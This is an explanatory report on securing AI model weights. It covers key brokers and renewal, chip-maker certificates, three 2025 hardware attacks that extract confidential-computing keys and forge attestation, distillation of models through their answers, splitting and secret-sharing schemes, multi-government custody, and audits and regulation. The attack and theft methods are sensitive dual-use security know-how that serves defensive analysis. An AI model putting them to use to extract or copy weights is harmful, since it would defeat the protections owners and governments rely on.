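The manifest requires a server to keep renewing its permission. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase the data key. Suppose a policy requires hourly renewal, a bank's server renews at 2:00, and the AI company ends the contract at 2:05. The broker refuses the next request, and the server stops by 3:00.

A shorter key renewal period cuts off a dishonest customer sooner but makes an honest one more vulnerable to outages. With hourly renewal, a 70-minute network fault stops the bank's service. Some governments want sites with no outside connection. These sites can't reach an external broker, so they need one on the premises, which again weakens the AI company's control.

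The renewal rule works only if the server enforces it. The bank's administrators control the computer's clock and could turn it back to keep using an expired permission, so the protected software needs a time source they can't change. The software also has to erase the data key, and Siddique cautions that a program written in Python, the language of OPAQUE's software kit, can't show that it has wiped a key from memory just by logging that it has. Erasing the 32-byte key would achieve little if 2 terabytes of decrypted weights stayed on the AI chips, so the server must also clear those.

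When it all works, the bank is left with an encrypted file that it can't open even after restarting the server, because the broker no longer supplies the key. In this limited sense the AI company has made a copy of its weights expire, which no signature or contract could do.

But renewal has no effect on weights that have already left protected memory. If someone at the bank extracted the decrypted weights in March, they can run them on other machines that never contact the broker. If they extracted only the data key, they can still decrypt the file on the bank's disks.

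### The chip maker as issuer

The broker relies on a key that the chip maker, not the AI company, put in each device. In Naskar's design, which nobody has yet built in silicon, the manufacturer creates a key pair for each chip, burns the private half into it, and issues a certificate for the public half. No software can read the private half. A developer who wants to license a model to one device then prepares:

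- device package = Encrypt(device's public key, model key ‖ digest of the approved app's certificate)

Only one device can open each package, and it passes the model key inside to its decryption circuit only if the approved app requests it. For 10,000 devices, the developer would make 10,000 packages of 256 bytes each, about 2.6 megabytes in all, every one containing the same model key.

The chip maker therefore personalises chips as a card bureau personalises cards, and it also issues the identities, because it decides which chips get a certificate. A bank can compare the number of cards it ordered with the number its bureau made, but an AI company has no such count for chips. If the maker, a dishonest employee or a government with power over the maker certified an extra identity, a program on any computer could use it to sign convincing evidence. Naskar's threat model excludes tampering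 by the manufacturer, and every chip scheme so far has had to make some such assumption. The weight owner decides which software and manifests to approve, but those approvals are only as reliable as the maker's certificates.

A thief who extracts the identity key from a single chip can forge evidence for an enclave that does not exist, using the approved measurement and his own transport key. The certificate, signature and challenge all pass the broker's checks, so the broker sends him the data key. Help Net Security makes the same point about OPAQUE's format, in which a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker. If the thief also has the encrypted file, a stolen chip key can expose the whole model, whereas a stolen card key exposes one account.

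The maker can revoke the chip's certificate once somebody discovers the theft. Until then, the AI company's best protection is to have the broker accept only the particular chips it expects, rather than any genuine chip. A key taken from a second-hand server would then be useless to the thief. The same list would help with smuggled hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips past US export controls between October 2024 and May 2025, before the Justice Department broke it up. Those chips are genuine, so evidence from them would pass any test of authenticity.

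If a thief got the maker's own certifying key, a list of expected chips would help less, because the thief could create a false identity with any details. The maker would have to replace the root certificate that every broker trusts, and probably the certificates of all its chips. A passport authority that loses its country key faces a similar problem, except that its forged documents still have to get past an officer.

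### Three attacks in the autumn of 2025

University researchers showed in September and October 2025 that extracting such secrets doesn't take a well-equipped laboratory. They published three attacks on the memory encryption that confidential computing relies on:

| Attack | What it exposed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Data in memory protected by Intel's SGX, and a way to get past AMD's check of the starting software | About $50 |
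| WireTap | The key with which an Intel SGX server signs its evidence | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Signing keys from newer Intel and AMD servers, enough to forge evidence | Under $1,000 |

The first two worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use, and also undermined the checks for NVIDIA's AI chips, because those chips depend on the processor beside them being trustworthy. In each case the attacker had to open the server, fit extra hardware to its memory, and control the software it was running, so the attack could not be done over the internet.

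All three attacks exploit a compromise that chip designers made to encrypt large memories without slowing them down. The processor hides the data from someone who reads the memory, but doesn't fully protect it from someone who can watch or alter the memory traffic over time. Intel and AMD responded that they don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

That answer is accurate, and cloud companies can reasonably add that they have guards, locked cages and cameras. But it leaves security dependent on the data-centre staff who can open a server, whom confidential computing was supposed to make harmless. They are among the insiders Habryka and Karnofsky argued about. In the case OPAQUE designed its format for, the customer owns the building and the server, and can open the server themselves. RAND's lowest class of attacker has a budget of up to $1,000, which would have covered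 the equipment for any of the three attacks.

A company that relies on confidential computing chips still needs the older physical security rules for the room that houses them, including having two people present whenever anyone opens a machine. It should also treat a server that goes missing for an afternoon as compromised. Confidential computing is still worth having because it stops people who steal an administrator's password, and many more people can do that than can reach the hardware unobserved.

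### A module that only answers questions

The more ambitious proposal is to move the weights into a device built like a hardware security module. Gekker and colleagues call it a secure weight module, and their experts ranked it eighth in importance. It would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant case. It would take in text and return text, and it would have no instruction for reading the weights.

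Even the best confidential computing systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A secure weight module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. In Gekker and colleagues' outline:

- The weights go into a store that the module can write to once. A separate area holds questions, intermediate results and answers.
- Fixed circuits connect the two areas and can only perform the operations needed to run a model.
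- An independent monitor watches for anything else and raises a fault.

A device this limited might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the weights cannot get out. Such a proof is probably hopeless for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. Because the store can be written only once, the owner can't quietly correct a model and a researcher can't experiment on one, so the module would suit finished models but not model development.

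Gekker and colleagues aim to lose less than 10% of performance. At a 10% loss, a company that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 11,100, which is affordable for a model worth stealing. They expect the special chip's design to limit speed more than the security around it.

The case is hard to build because it has to let heat out without leaving an opening for a probe. The 2-terabyte model needs 15 or more chips, which at 700 watts each give off more than 10 kilowatts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this problem for any enclosure around AI chips and suggests adapting memory that wipes itself when somebody tampers with it. If the model needs several modules, they also have to exchange intermediate results over protected links. The current US standard for such equipment was not written specifically for attacks by foreign states. Gekker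 and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing resistance at that level would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to take several years.

The proposals leave open who should create, hold and replace the module's keys. In today's confidential computing, the hardware maker does this by default, so the maker or its government could approve a false module for everyone's models. If the AI company held the keys, it could guard its own weights without relying on the maker, but a foreign government using the modules to check what the company was running would have to trust the company's account. A customer that wanted to be sure nobody else could switch off its service would object to either arrangement. Whoever held the keys would also control updates, which change the module's measurement, and an update that added a way to export weights would defeat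 the module's purpose. The choice is as much political as technical, and it would be better to make it before anyone makes the chips.

Other designs tie a model to specific chips. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips that use tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, so that a model runs correctly only on the chip it was prepared for. It also describes chips from the company Taalas, each with the weights of one model built permanently into its transistors. These chips run at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a general-purpose AI chip.

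Taalas markets its chips for their speed, but its method would also bring back part of the older custody practice, because a company can number, count and grind up the chips that hold a model. The factory still receives the complete weights to make the chips, and a thief with a good laboratory might read the weights from the transistors. A stolen chip also keeps working, and a company that wanted to sell a new model every few months would have to manufacture new chips each time.

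### Copying a model through its answers

Even a perfect module has to release the model's answers, and those answers help a competitor. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate its replies, without accessing the weights, the data key or the enclave.

The limits on outgoing data don't help much either. If a rival collects a billion tokens of answers at four bytes each, the total is 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth the size of the weights file. A data centre that sends customers a million tokens a second produces that much in 17 minutes, so the rival's share would be hard to notice if it were spread over a month and a few hundred accounts. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the collection would cost $10,000.

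A distilled imitation will usually be weaker than the original model, especially on questions unlike the ones the rival asked, and the rival has to pay to train it. Distillation may still be the more serious leak for a company worried about its lead over competitors, because it is cheap and anyone with an account can try it. If the worry is that a terrorist will remove a dangerous model's refusals, a stolen weights file is worse, since it contains all of the model's capabilities.

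Gekker and colleagues list several ways to make a model's answers less useful for imitation. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 100,000 of them. At two bytes each, returning them all would give an imitator 200 kilobytes of data per token, instead of four bytes of text. The service can return only the few most likely, or none. It can also withhold the model's reasoning, add a little random noise, and look for accounts whose questions seem designed to cover everything the model knows.

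These defenses have drawbacks. Some customers use the probabilities to judge a model's confidence, and many want to see its reasoning so they can check the answer. Monitoring for suspicious questions stops working once the rival writes more ordinary ones. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a hardware security module can offer without revealing its keys. Nobody has done comparable work for AI models, and Gekker and colleagues consider such work necessary to get the full benefit of a secure weight module.

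According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading US laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models by Chinese rivals. The institute, a free-market think tank, recommends granting this protection to laboratories that agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent checks of the risks. Cooperation would at least let the laboratories compare suspicious accounts, since a rival that spreads its questions across several services is harder for any one of them to notice.

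## Dividing a model or its release authority among organisations, 2018 to 2026

Companies or governments that don't trust one another to run a key broker can instead try to share control of the model by dividing the decryption key, the weights, or the right to approve each use. The choice among these matters most once the model is running.

| What the members divide | While the model is stored | While the model is running |
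|---|---|---|
| The decryption key | Too few members cannot open the file | The server holds the whole key and all the weights |
| The weights, in different pieces | Each member has a real part of the model | The pieces stay apart if members exchange intermediate results |
| The weights, in random shares | Each member has only noise | The shares remain noise, but the computation is very slow |
| The right to approve use | No protection from someone who already has the file and its key | Protection only if the servers enforce the approvals |

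Shamir's scheme works well for splitting the decryption key. But when a model runs all day, protecting its weights in storage is the smaller problem, so most of the research concerns the weights themselves.

### One layer each

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which several parties can train or run a model only if all of them agree. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind proposed splitting the model among the parties as a way to do this with little added computation. They considered the cryptographic methods of the time far too slow for training large networks.

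A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Suppose Alice holds the weights of the first layer and Bob holds the rest. To run the model, Alice puts the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections for her layer. Neither can run the model alone, and the only extra work is sending the intermediate results.

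Bob, however, could train a replacement for Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues measured the security of a split by how much training that would take:

- hardness = training steps needed to restore a given performance ÷ training steps the original model needed to reach it

A hardness of 1 means the stolen part doesn't help the thief, and 0 means the thief recovers the model at once. They assumed a strong attacker who had all the training data and every weight except the missing ones.

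The researchers trained five systems, reset part of each to random values, and retrained it in up to four ways. The systems were two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three agents that learned to play video games or complete tasks in simulated 3D worlds. Both classifiers needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully, but often much less to recover most of their performance. The agents were harder to restore, probably because a damaged agent plays badly and so gets poor experience to learn from. One agent became much easier to restore when the attacker also had the trained agent's record of past games.

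The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard it was to complete the model. Martic and colleagues made AlexNet's layers 50% larger and 50% smaller, a roughly tenfold difference in total size, and found no significant change in difficulty. Partners therefore can't make a split fair just by holding equal numbers of weights.

The 40% figure is an upper limit, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and thought that much faster ones probably exist. At that rate, completing a stolen part of a model as expensive as GPT-4, which RAND reported cost $78 million to train, would cost about $31 million. That is three times the budget RAND assigns to a state's routine operation, but only 3% of the budget it assigns to a top-priority one. Bob also sees the output of Alice's layer every time they run the model. If he knows the inputs, he can train a copy of her layer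 directly on those inputs and outputs, which should be much easier than the test Martic and colleagues ran. Martic and colleagues mention access to past intermediate results as a risk that needs more study.

### Calculating with random shares

Secure multi-party computation keeps the weights in random shares even while the model runs. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results, and members can do this without seeing the weights. Suppose two members hold shares of the weights 7 and 4, again using remainders after division by 17, and the inputs are 3 and 2:

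- the shares of 7 are 11 and 13, which add up to 24 and leave 7
- the shares of 4 are 9 and 12, which add up to 21 and leave 4
- the first member computes 11 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 51, which leaves 0
- the second member computes 13 × 3 + 12 × 2 = 63, which leaves 12
- together they have 0 + 12 = 12, and the true answer is 7 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 29, which also leaves 12

If the members revealed such totals after every layer, anyone who collected enough of them could solve for the weights. The intermediate results therefore have to stay in shares too, so from the second layer on the members have to multiply two secret numbers, a weight w and an input x. For each multiplication they use up a prepared set of random numbers, a, b and c = a × b, which they also hold in shares. They reveal only d = w − a and e = x − b, and then use their shares to compute:

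- w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

Nobody learns w or x from d and e, because a and b are random and the members never reuse them. Other steps need more communication. Many networks, for example, replace negative numbers with zero, and the members need several rounds of messages to do this without learning which numbers are negative.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first test on a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes per token with three parties. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) compares this with an overhead of less than 7% for the protected hardware that a key broker checks.

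Newer systems are faster, at least on small models. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, ran the language model GPT-Neo on 128 tokens of text in 5.1 seconds, using two servers with one graphics processor each. The servers exchanged 3.9 gigabytes and used up 65.7 gigabytes of material prepared in advance, so a thousand requests would use up 65.7 terabytes. They assume that a trusted dealer prepares this material, and two rival governments would have to agree on the dealer. They also treat the weights as public by default and hide only the user's input, so joint custody of the weights would require more resources.

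Distance makes it slower still. Another model, BERT-base, took 1.15 seconds in the laboratory and an estimated 9.9 seconds over a slower connection with a delay of 4 milliseconds. Delays between continents are often more than 40 milliseconds.

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems of this kind. The largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest commercial models have more than a trillion. For a model of 70 billion, they project minutes to hours of computation per token. These projected times are rough, because only one of the 1,891 pairs of systems was directly comparable. More worrying for rival governments, 55 of the 62 systems are designed for parties that follow the rules but try to learn what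 they can from the messages they receive, and only four protect against a party that cheats.

Homomorphic encryption would suit joint custody even better. One data centre would run the model on encrypted numbers, and the members would share the key that decrypts the answers. Martic and colleagues describe this as a way for the key holders to keep control over how the model is used. But Das and colleagues cite an estimate that current methods take roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary computation.

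### A small part in a safe place

Microsoft researchers looked for a way to divide a model that would need much less cryptography. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to let a customer's server or phone do most of a model's computation without exposing the model to theft. It uses singular value decomposition to write each table of weights as a sum of simpler tables, ranked by size. The company keeps the few largest on a secure computer and puts the rest on the customer's device.

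For each divided layer:

1. The safe computer adds a random number, the mask, to the layer's input and sends the result to the device.
2. The device multiplies it by the exposed part of the weights and sends back the answer.
3. The safe computer removes the effect of the mask, which it worked out in advance, and adds the result from its own part.

Suppose a weight of 11 is split into a safe part, 7, and an exposed part, 4. If the input is 3 and the mask is 10, the device receives 13, calculates 4 × 13 = 52, and returns 1, the remainder after division by 17. The safe computer subtracts 4 × 10 = 40 to get −39, which has the same remainder as 12, and adds 7 × 3 = 21 to 12. The total is 33, which equals 11 × 3 and leaves a remainder of 16. Without the mask, the device could collect enough inputs and outputs to calculate the missing part. Refael and colleagues also show that the safe computer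 has to keep at least two of the simpler tables for each layer it protects, because the device could calculate a single missing one from a few queries.

They tested three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In each, for some types of layer, removing fewer than ten of the simpler tables from a single block raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from about 10 to thousands. They then tried to repair an exposed copy of the smaller model Phi-2 by fine-tuning it for ten passes through a public dataset. This failed when the device did between 92% and 97.5% of the work, but recovery became easier as they exposed more of the model. The attack was weak, since a foreign state could afford more than ten passes, and Martic and colleagues allowed their attacker up to the full cost of the original training.

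Refael and colleagues estimated the speed by simulating a simplified Llama 2 with a third of its layers divided. The safe computer accounted for less than one millisecond of the 222-millisecond total delay and did only 1.5% of the operations. But it also has to prepare fresh masks, which requires the same multiplication that the device will do later, so for the divided layers the company can move its work to quieter hours but cannot avoid it.

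The original proof assumes a device that follows the protocol. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) added random checks that make the safe computer very unlikely to accept a false answer from a cheating device. Both proofs assume that the exposed weights don't help a thief, which only experiments support. It would be simpler to scramble the entire model so that anyone could run it without being able to read it, but Jain and colleagues note that this is far off. Scrambling a program that checks whether 32 bits are all 1 takes an estimated 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6-gigabyte file.

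With SLIP, the AI company can end a customer's use of the exposed weights, even on hardware the customer controls, by refusing to do its small part of the computation. But the company keeps the complete model, so SLIP protects the model from the customer rather than dividing control between equals. SLIP's secure computer also handles the customer's data at every divided layer. A bank whose records may not leave the building would therefore need the secure part on its premises, inside protected hardware.

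### Pieces that stop fitting together

A thief who steals every holder's layers, even months apart, has the whole model. Holders of a threshold key can prevent the equivalent theft by refreshing their shares. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a similar method for weights. It is designed for large groups of strangers who train and run a model together over the internet, with each machine holding a few consecutive layers. Without this protection, an attacker could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until he had collected every layer.

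To prevent this, neighbouring machines regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one machine multiplies its input by 4 and the next by 5, so that together they multiply by 20:

- After a first change by a factor of 2, the machines multiply by 8 and 2.5, which still makes 20.
- After a second change by a factor of 5, they multiply by 40 and 0.5, which also makes 20.
- A thief with the first machine's weights from before the second change and the second machine's from after it multiplies by 8 × 0.5 = 4.

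Both machines then delete the factor. In this example the factor is one number, so a thief need only guess that number, but in a real model it is a large table. The table had 2,048 rows and columns in one model that Long and colleagues examined. They make newcomers wait long enough that no one can collect pieces from both before and after a single change, because those pieces together would reveal the factor.

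With a change every 30 seconds, answers took about 3% longer, network traffic rose by 0.1%, and the graphics processors needed 10% more memory. After 10,000 changes the models still worked normally, as long as the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights on disk. Long and colleagues then gave an attacker every layer of a model with a billion parameters, each taken at a different time. Repairing the model took at least 60% of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

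These results come from simulations on single machines and from models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. The protection also weakens quickly if one attacker controls many machines. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a matching set of pieces as roughly T × (3pR)ˢ, where T is the number of changes, p the attacker's fraction of the machines, R the number of copies of each piece and S the number of pieces. With ten pieces, five copies of each and a change every 30 seconds for a year, an attacker with 1% of the machines has a chance of about 0.6%. Doubling that share to 2% multiplies the result by 1,024, so the attacker would almost certainly succeed.

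Five governments that each held a fifth of the model would know one another, so none could rejoin under a false name, but each would have far more than 1% of the machines. Changing the weights would still help against an outside thief who broke into one country's site at a time. The group would also have to consider an attack in which the same input passes through the model at two different times, which lets the thief calculate the missing factor. Long and colleagues regard this attack as impractical and easy to prevent, but a government that may ask the model anything could submit the same question every month.

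Long and colleagues warn that if nobody can extract a model, nobody can fully inspect it or easily shut it down. They suggest that members with different interests monitor the model's behaviour together.

### Sharing the decision

Other proposals leave the weights in one place and divide the decision to use them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives the example of investors who pool their money to train a model but have different requirements for it. It suggests they could hold random shares of every parameter, encrypt the model so that decryption needs everyone's private key, or rely on protected hardware.

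*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies. In a pilot phase, the members would train a frontier model on a jointly acquired cluster secure enough to withstand espionage by other states. They could then offer the model to users directly through an interface, or transfer it to licensed organisations in member states, which would provide access. Transfer would give faster service and satisfy members who want the weights. But each licensed organisation would have a complete copy, so joint control would depend on all of them complying with their licences.

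Gomes proposes a quorum for restrictions on AI chips instead. Several states would have to agree before anyone activated a control built into the hardware, so that no single government could use it for censorship or political repression. Every action would go into a public log, civil society groups would carry out audits, and the powers would expire unless members renewed them.

Approvals also have to work across borders. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies digital signatures as the strongest candidate for international checks, because another country can verify them even when the company running the model does not cooperate. The countries first have to agree on whose signatures to accept, which key infrastructure to trust and what the checks require.

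### Five governments and one key

To see how such a scheme might fail, suppose five governments pay for a model that runs in one of their countries. Each government has a share of the key, any three can together release the key to the servers, and the servers must renew their permission every week.

If the members required unanimity, as the definition of shared model governance does, one refusal would stop the model. If each of the five governments had a 5% chance of failing to approve in any week, because of a dispute, an election or a technical fault, the model would be out of service for about 12 weeks a year. If only three approvals were needed, it would lose a week about once in 17 years. These figures assume that failures are independent, but real disputes are not. Three members of the same alliance could switch the model off together at any time.

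The same three members can also take the model, because once they combine their shares they can decrypt any copy of the file they have, for any purpose. The members might agree to require three votes for renewals and five for a new copy of the weights, but three members with the key could ignore the second rule. The hardware that holds each share could block forbidden requests, but each government controls its own hardware. To require unanimity before anyone copies the weights, a group needs a separate key that takes five shares, and must keep the decrypted weights away from all its members.

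When a member leaves, the other four can refresh their shares so that the departing member's share no longer works. They can't take back a copy of the weights it has already received, so a group that expects departures would do better to give members access through an interface rather than copies. A departing member that paid a fifth of the costs will probably want something in return, and the members should agree on this before training starts.

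The members might want to lower the threshold so that two governments could release the key immediately in an emergency, such as a cyberattack on a Sunday night. But two governments could then release it at any time. It would be safer for three governments to approve emergency uses in advance, for a limited period, and have the servers enforce the conditions. Stopping the model could require fewer votes than starting it, unless hospitals or power grids had come to depend on it.

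Seizure by the host government is the hardest case. A host that can take over a running server does not need any shares, because the weights are already in memory. Protected chips would make the weights harder to extract but, as the 2025 attacks showed, may not stop someone who can open the machines. The other four could refuse the next renewal, but that would not affect weights already extracted.

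Spreading the layers over five countries would limit the host to a fifth of the model, but it would also slow every answer. If each step between countries took 50 milliseconds, each token would spend a quarter of a second in transit, so each user would get at most four tokens per second. The system could still handle many conversations at once. Long and colleagues cite a system that reached six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model spread over the internet. Such speeds might be acceptable for research or government analysis, but not for a popular commercial service.

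### The June 2026 directive

A host government may be able to cut off access to a model without seizing anything. The US order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reached the company at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish it at the time.

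Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said it had seen only minor findings, which other public models could match. It complied but called the action a misunderstanding. The company has an obvious interest in that view. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

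The law firm Mayer Brown explained the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, and it treated answering a foreign user's question over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

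On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), so it lasted 18 days.

The US government controlled who could use the two models without holding a key, a share or a copy of the weights. It needed only a company within its jurisdiction that could switch them off. The directive let the government stop the models but not run them, and it would not have affected stolen copies or weights that people had already downloaded. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so Americans lost access too.

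In the example of the five governments, the one that hosts the servers would have this power in addition to its share of the key. The others could not outvote it, whatever the threshold. Running the model in two countries would help if each site could keep running if the other closed.

An order like this could also disable an AI company's custody scheme. Mayer Brown points out that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems could need licences too. Suppose a company had divided its top private key among five officers, any three of whom could use it together, and three of the five were not US citizens. If the order covered their work with the key, only two officers could have taken part that evening, and the company could not have used the key even to revoke another key that had been stolen. Companies that choose key holders for independence should therefore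 also check how many of them a single government could exclude at once.

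## Auditing custody: what records and inspectors can show, 2024 to 2026

Suppose the company with the 2-terabyte model tells a regulator that two people approve every staff session on its weights, and that nobody outside the company has a copy. An auditor can check the first claim fairly well by comparing records that different teams keep. The second is much harder to check, because a copy on a stranger's disk doesn't change the company's own files.

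### A month of records

The auditor arrives in October to check September. Any single record shows only what somebody or some program wrote down, so the auditor compares each one with a second source:

| Record | Second source | Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of authorised copies: 12 at the start, 2 added, 1 destroyed, so 13 | A scan of the company's storage | 14 copies | An engineer kept a private copy |
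| Key broker's log: 4,310 releases of the data key | Server start-ups in the data centres' logs | 4,307 start-ups | Forged requests from a server that doesn't exist, or three harmless retries |
| Two-party approvals: 45 | Staff sessions in the servers' logs | 46 sessions | An administrator bypassed the approval software |
| Answers billed to customers | Data leaving the data centre | 5% more data than the answers explain | A slow theft, or an inaccurate meter |

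The scan looks for files whose digests match the signed manifest or the company's list of encrypted copies. It finds renamed copies but misses any that an engineer has quantised or encrypted under their own key, because those have different digests. The broker's log covers only keys the broker released. It would not reveal an administrator who read the data key from a running server's memory.

Comparing approvals with sessions exposes someone who skipped the second approver, but not two people who colluded. The pattern of approvals may help detect collusion. If the same two engineers approved each other's requests 19 times out of 20, usually within five seconds, the auditor should ask how carefully they read the requests.

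Traffic is the hardest record to reconcile. A data centre that sends 4 megabytes of text a second sends about 10.4 terabytes in September. A 500-gigabyte copy of the model would add 4.8% to that, and a 200-gigabyte copy 1.9%. A thief who took the smaller copy over a year would add about 0.16% a month, and the company's normal traffic varies unpredictably by much more than that. Total traffic also includes packet overhead. If the company streams answers one token at a time, each four bytes of text may travel with 40 bytes or more of addressing and control data. The auditor would do better to measure the text itself at a single gateway, and to treat any other route out of the data centre as a fault.

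These comparisons fail if one person can edit both sources, much as DigiNotar's intruder altered its logs. An auditor should find out who can change each record before relying on it.

### Nothing missing and nothing extra

An inspector who finds all 100 of a ship's numbered code books has shown that none is missing, but someone may still have photographed them, as John Walker's case proved. To show that no extra copy of the weights exists, an inspector would have to search every disk in the world. In practice, inspectors can search only the company's systems and, if the contracts allow it, those of its cloud providers.

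A clean audit is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the audit would catch a real theft:

- chance of theft after a clean audit = (chance of theft × chance the audit misses it) ÷ chance the audit finds nothing

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone stole the weights last year, and the audit would detect 60% of thefts and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of theft falls to 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4 ÷ 0.988). If the audit would detect only 10% of thefts, the chance falls only to 1.8%, and the company has learned almost nothing. The auditor can't determine the detection rate by reading the company's documents, so someone has to test it with staged thefts.

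### What Europe requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for the makers of general-purpose AI models. Its security duties appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a reprint by a non-profit that works on AI risk. Companies that sign the code agree to protect their weights until they either publish them or securely delete them. The main duties on the weights are to:

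- keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored"
- control access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encrypt weights in storage and transport with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer
- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents
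- use confidential computing "as appropriate"
- admit only necessary staff to data centres, and inspect them regularly for unauthorised people and devices
- name the people and programs that may reach the weights, and check that list at least every six months

An auditor can get the first record in the September example from the registry. The code's measures for companies include limiting how many people can work with the weights directly, capping the rate of output from programs that use them, and checking the backgrounds of staff who might get access. The code does not list two-party approval or a log of key releases.

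A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office. A company that keeps its top keys in a hardware security module might need to do this, even though such keys are usually kept there. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

The code calls for regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then as appropriate to the risk. Large companies hold the weights most worth stealing, but a leading AI company with a large security team could reasonably decide that its own expertise was adequate and not bring in outside reviewers.

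The official *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also bars the executive who monitors risk from running research or products, and requires someone to assure the board that the protections are adequate, with internal audit staff and outside help where appropriate. After a serious incident, the company has to report the dates, the chain of events and the root cause as far as it knows them. After a theft, it might be able to report only the date it noticed.

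The code is voluntary, and a company can meet its obligations under the AI Act, the EU law behind the code, in other ways. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those obligations through requests for information, access to models and recalls, on the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An official could use a request for information to obtain the registry and compare it with other records.

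### California and Washington

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish its own safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

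The law sets no minimum standard for that security and doesn't define "unreleased", so a lawyer could dispute whether the word covers a model that customers use online but can't download. The law also bans materially false statements about how a company is following its framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If a company had published a two-party rule and knew that its administrators regularly bypassed it, the mismatch between approvals and sessions could become evidence against the company. BillTrack50, a site that follows legislation, puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which the law's main duties apply.

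Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Weight theft counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, probably nobody would be hurt at first, so the company might not have to report the theft under this rule.

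Employees may be able to report what records miss. For example, one might see a colleague copy weights to a private disk, which a scan of the company's storage might never detect. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing staff who report certain dangers or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Officials will use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory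 licences or advance approval.

By 13 October the administration had still not published the scheme. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says this left it unclear which models the scheme covers. The order's testing provisions concern what a model can do, and an official could run the tests without learning who can copy the weights. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 18 September, would add mandatory requirements.

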